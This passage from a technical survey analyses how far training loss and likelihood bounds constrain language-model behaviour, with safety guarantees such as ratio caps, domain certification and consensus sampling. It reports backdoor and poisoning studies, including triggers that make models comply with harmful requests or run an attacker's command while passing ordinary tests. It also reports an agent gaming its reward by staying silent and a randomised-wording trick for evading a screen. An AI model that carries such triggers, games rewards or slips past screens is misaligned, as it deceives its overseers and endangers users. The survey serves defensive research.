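1. For every predictor of human behavior, there is another that agrees with it until the event happens and then pursues the goal. This is twin A, with the event as its trigger.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the goal and one further number that the construction needs, plus a small constant.
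3. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Data from before the event can't lower this ratio, because until then both predictors give the same probabilities.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives the twins' behavior a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more. An agent can switch to that behavior for a total divergence of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

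The agent can then score almost as high as possible on the goal while staying close to the imitator, even if the humans who supplied the data would never have acted that way. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

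Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so no real system uses it, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and reinforcement learning might not find it. Whether the policy is harmful depends on the goal. Still, the proof shows that even an ideal learner can't rule out twin A, however much past data it has, and that only its prior can make the twin improbable.

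Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent got more reward when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used little more, because Mixtral itself predicts that a conversation of empty turns will continue that way. The 10-nat agents did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untuned model's teaching better than the 20-nat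 agents' 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time.

An agent with a budget of 10 nats can do in every conversation what the base model does in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model imitates. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower.

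The experiment was small, the failure was mild, and the team discarded one of the seven agents because it had learned too little. The agents found a simple behavior that earned reward, but the silence was not a response to an unprecedented event, so the experiment doesn't test the whole theorem.

### What training favors

One objection is that the twins are artificial. Somebody has to choose twin A's trigger and harmful text, and there is no evident reason ordinary training on ordinary text would produce either. The prior in the compression bound seems to support this objection, because it halves a model's weight for each extra bit. Twin A's 5,000 extra bits therefore give it 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of H.

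However, the proof doesn't require these weights to resemble the probabilities that training produces each model. Using them as odds would require showing that training selects models in this way, and that the harmless model has the shorter description. The second condition isn't obvious. A model trained on web text has already learned many harmful continuations, and safety training teaches it when to withhold them. A rule that fails to withhold them in a few cases may be shorter than one that covers every case.

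Because the theorem holds for every model at once, it can't rule out models with nearly the same loss but different rare behavior. Any assurance that a real model is not one of these has to come from an assumption about what training favors.

Some evidence suggests that training favors sensible behavior in situations it never covered. In the experiment with a's and b's, models with random weights never balanced the letters after a rule-breaking prompt. Ordinary training raised the rate to 43.7%, although the loss did not reward this behavior. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the increase to the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. But the trained models still failed more than half the time, and their success rate varied from 34% to 63% between runs, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

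The objection is weak for twin B because real models already resemble it. Angell and colleagues sampled safety-trained models thousands of times and found harmful answers that rarely appeared in a single reply. Nobody had to plant this behavior, and safety training can easily fail to remove rare misbehavior of this kind.

The objection is stronger for twin A, where most of the evidence comes from researchers who planted triggers on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few poisoned documents. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger but otherwise write normally, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with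 100 documents.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the loss on each of those tokens can change by at most 13 nats, learning the trigger can change the average training loss by at most 0.00002 nats per token. The model still learned the behavior, because the poisoned documents were in the training data and learning them lowered the loss. The experiment shows that anyone who relies on training's tendency to produce some models rather than others also has to know what is in the corpus, down to a few hundred documents. It doesn't show that clean text produces triggers.

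Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more harmful behavior than gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well this worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behavior. They did not test whether behaviors planted in pretraining persist through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

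In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models that run commands on a computer, then trained the models only on clean data. The poisoning taught the models to run an attacker's command after a trigger, and this behavior persisted through the clean training. With 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger. The rates were 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With another kind of trigger, even the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

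Ordinary tests did not reveal the planted behavior. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pretraining were within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of their responses to prompts without the trigger.

Other results from the same study support the objection. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger. This is limited evidence, because the test was for one particular command that a clean model had no reason to write. The attack also became much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or one in 200,000, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the harder trigger, in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, so the number needed seems to depend heavily on the behavior and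 on what training comes afterwards.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports four training runs that differed only in their random seed. Their final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the share of triggered cases in which the planted behavior appeared ranged from 23% to 99.7% across the runs.

A preference for simple explanations may even help create a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data with little or no effect by itself can produce a behavior tied to a trigger once similar clean examples are added. The paper uses a simple regression model to suggest a possible reason. If every example is poisoned, the simplest explanation links the unusual behavior to the whole task. Clean examples of the same task contradict that explanation, and the trigger then distinguishes the poisoned examples from the rest.

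## What low loss does imply about behavior

Low average loss pushes a model to reproduce what real text contains, but it can't rule out harmful behavior that real text lacks. Log loss heavily penalizes a model for assigning almost no probability to text that people write, so low loss mostly implies lower limits on how likely a model is to do something.

### Imitating harmful text

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove a theorem about imitation. They treat each response as one long piece of text and measure a model's error on a prompt by the total variation distance between its distribution of responses and the real one. Suppose the average distance over all prompts is at most B, and a share h of the prompts concerns harmful topics. Then

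average distance on harmful prompts ≤ B/h

This follows because the overall average is h times the average on harmful prompts plus (1 − h) times the average on the others, and that second average can't be negative.

They define a topic as harmful if most real text about it is harmful. With B = 0.02 and h = 0.1, the distance on harmful prompts is at most 0.2. If real text responds to these prompts harmfully 90% of the time, the model must do so at least 70% of the time. With h = 0.001, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. The theorem is informative only if h is larger than B.

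Su and colleagues take a real value of h from Meta's Llama 2 report, where a classifier flagged about 0.2% of training documents as harmful. With B = 0.02, that gives a limit of 10. They think 0.2% is a large underestimate, because the classifier scored each line separately and flagged a document only if its average score was at least one half. A bomb recipe that is mostly ordinary chemistry could go unflagged.

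The value of B is a bigger problem. B includes a complexity penalty of √(k/2n), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of training prompts. Su and colleagues estimate that n is above ten billion and k is at most about a billion, and conclude that the penalty is below 1. At those values it is 0.22, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless more than 22% of prompts concern harmful topics. Reducing the penalty to 0.02 would take 1.25 trillion prompts. Their estimate also uses a prior whose width depends on the trained weights, although a valid prior can't depend on the training data.

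The rest of B is the average distance on the training prompts. Measuring it requires knowing the real probability of every response. Su and colleagues expect it to be small because training minimizes the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality uses that divergence to bound the distance. But guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.02 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0008 nats per response. If OpenAI's published losses are in nats per token, GPT-4o's divergence is at least 14 nats over 500 tokens of code.

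A large distance between exact texts doesn't mean the model behaves differently from the writers it imitates. Two people with the same opinions would rarely write the same 500 tokens, so the distance between their replies could be close to 1. It makes more sense to sort responses into harmful and harmless and compare the rates. The same proof then limits the average gap between the model's rate of harmful responses and the writers' rate, but someone still has to show that the overall gap is small.

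The qualitative conclusion that base models imitate harmful text is surely right, as the toxic outputs of Llama 2's base model suggest. Su and colleagues also argue that a harmful request can always be reworded to get a harmful response. This argument requires further assumptions, including that safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful responses a model has learned.

### Coverage

Chen and colleagues use the coverage profile to measure how far the model's probability falls below the real one, which is what matters for rare responses. Cov_N is the probability that a response drawn from real text has a real probability at least N times the model's. If Cov₁₀ is 1%, the model gives 1% of real responses at most a tenth of their real probability.

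The KL divergence K of whole responses is the average of ln(P/M) over real text, so it can't be small if many responses have a large ratio. For N above e, this gives

Cov_N ≤ K / ln(N/e)

With K at 14 nats, guaranteeing that Cov_N is at most 10% requires an N of about 10⁶¹.

Coverage determines how well best-of-N sampling works. This method draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If a model gives good responses a tenth of their real probability, drawing about ten times as many samples compensates. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to succeed, and that without it the method fails for some ways of scoring.

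The paper's main result is that coverage generalizes faster than log loss. For example, if a one-in-a-thousand outcome is missing from the training set, the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. K is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1% for every N above 1.

For sequences, Chen and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

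Cov_N ≤ (ln S_fine)/(n ln N) + [ln S_coarse + ln(1/δ)]/n

Here n is the number of training examples, and S_fine is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate closely. S_coarse is the smaller number needed when log-probabilities may be off by a fraction of ln N. Sequence length doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect both counts. In the proof, each training example with a ratio of N or more lowers the model's log-likelihood by about ln N nats relative to the true distribution, so a model with many such examples can't be the best fit. In the paper's graph experiments, coverage did not get worse as solutions got longer, although K did.

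The theorem assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates. It also doesn't yet give a useful number for a large language model. If we count the possible files for LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight and take 1.2 billion documents, (ln S_fine)/n could be as high as 8. The coarse count could be much smaller, but Chen and colleagues don't estimate it for real language models.

Coverage can also get worse while the loss improves. Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved and then got worse. For large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than the divergence did.

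A simplified version has only two possible paths per graph:

| Model's probabilities for the common and the rare rule | KL divergence (nats) | Success with 1 sample | Success with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% |

Moving from the first row to the second improves the loss and the typical answer but makes the rare rule harder to find by repeated sampling.

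Coverage applies to harmful responses in the data as much as to good ones. If real text is harmful with probability p, then at least p − Cov_N of that probability belongs to responses that the model covers. The model's own probability of harm therefore satisfies

q ≥ (p − Cov_N)/N

Suppose Cov₁₀ is 1%. If 5% of real responses are harmful, the model produces harmful responses at least 0.4% of the time. If only 0.1% are harmful, the formula gives no lower limit, because all of them could be among the uncovered 1%.

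Looking only at prompts where harm is common gives a better lower bound. If these prompts are a tenth of the total, up to 10% of the real responses to them may be uncovered. If half of those real responses are harmful, the model's average rate of harmful responses on these prompts is at least (0.5 − 0.1)/10, or 4%. An attacker who can recognize a working answer is in effect using best-of-N sampling. On a prompt with a 4% rate, 100 samples would include a harmful response 98% of the time.

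These figures are more realistic for short answers than for long ones, because the definition counts only exact matches, not paraphrases. Chen and colleagues suggest developing a "semantic" version of the definition. Coverage also never gives an upper limit on harm, since a model can cover real text almost perfectly and still misbehave in ways that never appear in real text.

### Falsehoods about facts seen once

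Matching real text also leads a base model to state some falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, in which the documents are independent, contain no errors and state at most one fact each.

Suppose 20% of the training documents each state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing predicts that about 20% of new documents will state facts absent from the training data. A model that matches real text must therefore assign about 20% probability to statements it has never seen. It can't distinguish the true statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

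The simplest form of their bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

A model is calibrated if the statements to which it assigns a given probability have that same real probability on average. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from this. The number of documents is n.

The factor of 300 makes this form useless for birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the bound subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version that subtracts only 2/364 and also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model states a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. They describe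 a calibrated method with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight.

Log loss encourages calibration. If we multiply the model's probabilities for any set A of responses by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, the derivative of the loss at s = 1 is M(A) − P(A), where M(A) is the model's probability of A and P(A) is the real one. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues apply this to the set of responses above a certain probability, but the calculation works for any set, including the harmful event.

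So if a base model is flexible enough to allow this adjustment, and no small adjustment would lower its loss, it produces harmful text as often as the corpus contains it. This argument for imitation doesn't require dividing by h, but it assumes that training continues until no small adjustment would help. Training may stop before then, because correcting the probability of a rare event lowers the loss very little.

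Kalai and colleagues also prove a result in which the "errors" can be any set of plausible texts that never occur in the training distribution. They use the model's probabilities to tell real texts from random errors in an equal mixture of the two. If possible errors far outnumber valid texts, a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as this test misclassifies texts. Harmful texts could count as errors here. But if the model's probabilities separate them from harmless text, the result doesn't imply that the model will produce them, and harmful text is often easy to recognize.

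The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is stronger than its theorem. They point out that their argument doesn't apply to facts that tend to appear more than once, or to systematic facts such as arithmetic. Most articles appear in several places, but models still invent references to articles, so other causes, such as limited capacity, must contribute.

Kalai and colleagues also deny that falsehoods are inevitable after pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the theorem because the program isn't calibrated. They argue that chat models still guess because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

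Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to avoid falsehoods. They use Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If only one unseen statement in a million is true, on average only a millionth of the probability that a model gives to new statements goes to true ones. Any model that generates new statements therefore almost certainly gives some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone doesn't prevent this. The lookup table avoids the problem because it generates no new statements. The assumption is reasonable for statements about what people ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly state a sum it has never seen.

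The bound also doesn't work well as a formula for predicting error rates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns treated it as an equation and fitted its coefficients. The coefficients varied widely with the model's type and size and with the data, so they rely only on the qualitative relationship between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination.

### Average loss as a predictor of ability

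Average loss often predicts how well models do on ordinary tasks, even where no theorem connects the two. For example, Lotfi and colleagues found a close correlation across four GPT-2 models.

That correlation is for an estimate of the loss that the theorem bounds, not for the bound itself. The published bounds get looser as the models get larger, so they would rank the models in the opposite order, usually with the smallest model having the best guarantee.

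Other studies disagree about how well loss predicts performance. Chen and colleagues cite some that fit scaling laws from pretraining loss to task performance, including *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre and colleagues). They also cite *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). In that paper and several others, loss was not always enough to predict performance, and lower loss sometimes went with worse results. Feng Chen and colleagues (2025) found that success with many samples can decline as pretraining continues, much as in the graph experiment.

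The two groups of findings are compatible. Models that differ greatly in size or training usually differ in many abilities, and the average loss reflects that. Among models with similar losses, performance on a task may depend on a small part of the text or on later training. A benchmark score is also an average over many questions, and it mostly reflects common successes and failures. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses would hardly affect either average.

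If loss predicts broad ability, a lower loss is a reason to worry more about misuse. A model that predicts biology papers better has probably learned more biology, including the dangerous parts.

### Removing text from the training data

Data-filtering experiments test whether a developer can remove one kind of dangerous knowledge without making a model worse in general. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used a trained classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage of training.

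O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and its answer is the choice with the lowest perplexity, adjusted for length.

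On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models with "circuit breaking", a safety method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

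Perplexity is a form of log loss, so the second version shows that log loss can reveal a specific change when measured on the right text. An average over a whole corpus could easily hide the same change. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the text and filtering raises the loss on that topic by half a nat per token, the overall average rises by only 0.0005 nats.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore to the filtered models, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. When circuit breaking was the only protection, further training on even ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Specialist knowledge evidently takes far more text to learn than the gibberish trigger, which needed only 250 poisoned documents. A filter that misses a few documents may therefore still keep out the knowledge but not the trigger.

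Filtering may work even better for larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, and harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with scale, and for their largest models it made training compute 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability.

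These results support the view that models learn specialist knowledge mostly from text about it. A bound on average loss does not provide this evidence about training. The results are weaker evidence about behavior that needs little specialist knowledge, such as insulting or deceiving a user.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at this. But no defense they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant passage.

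## Likelihood guarantees that put a ceiling on chosen outputs

A theorem can put a ceiling on a harmful output's probability under the deployed model by comparing that model, output by output, with a trusted reference model.

### Ratio caps

Let G be the trusted reference and M the deployed model. A ratio cap is a number R such that, for every prompt c and every possible output x,

M(x | c) ≤ R × G(x | c)

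Adding this up over all the outputs in a harmful event A gives

M(A | c) = Σ M(x | c) ≤ R × Σ G(x | c) = R × G(A | c)

If the deployed model gives every output at most R times its probability under the reference model, then an event with probability p under the reference has probability at most Rp under the deployed model. This bound holds for every event, so nobody has to define harm in advance. But its usefulness depends on how safe the reference is. If R is 100, guaranteeing that a harmful response has probability at most one in ten billion requires a reference that produces it with probability at most one in a trillion.

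The idea comes from research on copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) states the same inequality and credits it to Vyas, Kakade and Barak, who compared a model with one trained without access to a protected work.

KL divergence limits only the average of the logarithm of this ratio. Even the KL divergence from M to G, which penalizes M for favoring outputs that are unlikely under the reference, allows a model to use its whole budget on one event. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) calculates the difference. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion under the reference, which is 20.7 nats, and the budget is half that, 10.4 nats. If the budget limits the log ratio for every output, R is about 32,000 and the event has a probability of at most one in 32,000, but if it limits only the average, the event can happen 53% of the time.

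*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses an average of this kind to keep a strong model close to a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text. Its budget grows with every token, so at the paper's setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats. A typical protected passage of 50 tokens has a negative log-probability of only about 160 nats under the safe model. Vijayavallabh tested 758 protected passages and found that the budget gave no guarantee about any of them.

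A simple way to get a ratio cap that doesn't grow with length is to draw n complete responses from the trusted model and use any rule to choose one. A response can be chosen only if it was drawn, which has a probability of at most n × G(x | c), so R is n. Best-of-N sampling with 64 draws can therefore make a harmful response at most 64 times as likely as a single draw would, even if the scoring rule ranks harmful responses highest. For a typical 50-token passage, Vijayavallabh calculates a ceiling of about 10⁻⁶⁸.

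The drawback is that every response comes from the trusted model. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's vetting has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models. For copyright, the probability of an exact passage is easy to compute, but for harm, the p of a harmful event has to be estimated by testing or assumed.

### Domain certification

Developers usually want to deploy a stronger model than the one they trust. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, screen a strong general model with a small specialist. Their aim is to keep a chatbot on one subject, such as health, even when users attack it. The specialist, or guide model G, learns only from text on that subject. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

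1. The general model M writes a response x of T tokens to the prompt c.
2. The software computes the probability of x under M, given the prompt, and under G, without the prompt.
3. It returns x if M(x | c) ≤ 2^(kT) × G(x), where k is an allowance in bits per token.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after n failed tries it declines to answer.

The cap follows directly. The system never returns a response that fails the test. If a response passes, M gives it a probability of at most 2^(kT) × G(x) on each try, and there are at most n tries. The screened system S therefore satisfies

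S(x | c) ≤ n × 2^(kT) × G(x)

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so the limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. A jailbreak makes a forbidden response likely under M, and this high likelihood makes the response fail the test.

Emde and colleagues tried this on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. For medicine, M was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. In all three domains, when they set k so that the screen wrongly rejected 10% of on-subject text, 95% of off-subject test responses had a ceiling below one in ten billion.

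With stricter ceilings, the screen rejects more good responses. In the medical domain, a ceiling of one in 100,000 on every off-subject test response meant rejecting 15% of good responses. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, the unscreened model scored 73.4%. When a question counted as correct only if the screen also accepted the right answer, the score was 66.7% with a ceiling of one in 100,000 and 47.7% with one in ten billion.

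### What the guide's log loss does

The cap is easier to interpret in terms of log loss. If the guide's loss on a response is ℓ bits per token, then G(x) = 2^(−ℓT), and the ceiling becomes

n × 2^(−(ℓ − k)T)

Here, safety comes from a high log loss, that of the guide on the forbidden text itself. For medicine, the value of k that best separated the two kinds of text was 5.35. With one try, it gives these ceilings:

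| Guide's loss on the response (bits per token) | Ceiling for 20 tokens | Ceiling for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None |
| 6 | 1 in 8,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The permitted ratio, 2^(kT), grows exponentially with length and reaches about 10¹⁶¹ at 100 tokens. The ceiling loosens with length if the guide's loss per token is below k and tightens if it is above k. A fixed limit on the ratio would avoid the exponential growth, but nearly all long answers would exceed it and be rejected. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the general model gives each token of a good answer probability 0.1 and the weaker guide gives it 0.05, so after 100 tokens the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

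A more serious weakness is that each ceiling covers one exact response. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the ceilings for all forbidden responses is intractable, so they report the worst case in a test set instead. They suggest that a ceiling of about one in a billion would keep a service with ten requests a second to one forbidden response a year from such a set. But that calculation treats a limit on each response as a limit on the whole set. If a thousand responses were each at the ceiling, the total could be a thousand times higher.

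For a harmful behavior, the number of versions can be far larger. If there are 2^(vT) versions of T tokens, each with the same guide loss ℓ per token, their combined ceiling is n × 2^(−(ℓ − k − v)T). If ℓ is 8 bits and k is 5.35, the margin ℓ − k is 2.65 bits per token. A 100-token recipe with 80 places where either of two words would do has a v of 0.8, which still leaves a very low ceiling. A broad category of forbidden text that varies by 3 bits per token has no ceiling, because 3 bits exceeds the margin.

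An attacker might exploit this by asking the model to choose its wording at random. Each wording would then be less likely under M and more likely to pass the test, while the total probability of the behavior could stay high.

The guide can also assign high probability to harmful text. A medical guide is trained on many sentences about doses, so it may give a sentence with a dangerous dose almost as high a probability as one with the right dose. Emde and colleagues say that their guides probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that the method is better at "shushing" a model than at aligning it. Because the guide doesn't take the prompt into account, one trained on text about tax returns would also accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often one should shower.

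### Agreement among several models

VALID requires a trusted guide. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that some models in a group are safe, and does not require knowing which ones. In each round, its algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the response's probability under each model. If s of the models are assumed to be safe, it accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values. After R rounds without an acceptance, it declines to answer.

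In any one round, the chance of returning a given response is exactly the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever those are. Over R rounds, the probability of any harmful event is therefore at most R times its average probability under the safe models, for every prompt and response length.

This would work well against a planted trigger, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the k models. It would help less against jailbreaks that work on many models.

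The drawback is again refusals. Two safe models may word the same answer so differently that the algorithm almost never accepts anything, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. They see more promise in short or tightly specified answers, such as yes or no.

In a test on 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned any of these pictures, and with four rounds it answered every prompt. However, the test was easy, because the source that hid the number gave its own picture probability one. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also identifies unsafe models and excludes them from the group.

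### The cautious imitator

The imitation learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) also gives each action the lowest of several probabilities, here those assigned by the plausible hypotheses about one human demonstrator. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. It starts with a prior weight on each hypothesis and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. A hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses with at least as much weight, including itself.

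For example, suppose there are two plausible hypotheses about how a clerk replies to complaints:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Imitator acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask a question | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Insult the customer | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the clerk for help | | | 10% |

If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator acting alone is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. Requests for help loosen this limit slightly, because the demonstrator may take the action when asked. If the chance of asking is θ, the total probability of the action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. Over 500 tokens, these factors multiply to at most 1.65 if the chance of asking is 0.1% per token, and about 145 if it is 1%.

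The theorems assume that the true demonstrator is one of a countable set of hypotheses. Let w be the true demonstrator's prior weight and a the number of possible actions.

- The true hypothesis stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This requires α to be well below w.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s = a × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12). The imitator may ask infinitely often, but it asks less and less frequently.
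- If an event within the first t steps would have probability p with the demonstrator always acting, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays plausible has a limit that falls to zero as p does. For very small p, the limit is roughly t²s/(ln 1/p)³. This theorem also assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions.

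Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who sends restaurant preferences for three fussy clients. There were 531,441 hypotheses, and a client would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the 32,768 steps. The imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or with roughly 4% of those recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

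The theorems don't explain this success. With the run's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although a sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The limit on unlikely events would be below 1 only if ln(1/p) were above 6 × 10¹⁹, so in practice the theorem guarantees something only about events the demonstrator would essentially never cause. The simpler factor of 1 + θ per step is much more informative when the imitator rarely asks.

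The method does address hidden triggers. If a harmless hypothesis and a version of it with a harmful trigger are both plausible, the cautious imitator uses the lower of their two probabilities for the harmful behavior and asks for help, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator keeps some probability of that behavior. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator, as long as the true hypothesis stays plausible.

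Nobody knows how to compute this for a real language model, because it would require weighing every plausible model of human writers and finding the lowest probability any of them assigns to each token. If the candidates were the 2^(14 billion) possible files for LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight, with equal prior weights, α would have to be below 2^(−14 billion). A vast number of models would then count as plausible, and they might disagree so often that the imitator would rarely act alone.

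Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse the shortcut of training a few models and taking their lowest probabilities, unless there is a strong argument that those models cover all the relevant possibilities. If every model learned the same trigger from the same poisoned documents, the lowest probability of the triggered behavior would still be high. The assumption that the true demonstrator is among the candidates is also unrealistic when the demonstrators are human writers.

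### Bounding harm with a Bayesian predictor

The same reasoning can apply to an action's consequences instead of its wording. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes. The guardrail keeps a set of plausible theories of the world, selected by the same rule with α. It computes the probability of harm under each theory and blocks the action if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

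If the true theory has prior weight w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays at or below this highest value at all times and for all actions. The data don't have to be independent. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a version that uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. That version holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify the amount.

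The guardrails were tested in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. High rewards are desirable, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, so explosions were frequent, but it blocked almost everything when α was near 0, which led to few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions.

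The 1,024 theories had equal prior weights, so the guarantee applies only if α is below about one in a thousand, or below one in 20,000 for 95% confidence. These values are at the overcautious end. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the posterior and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in an approximate posterior.

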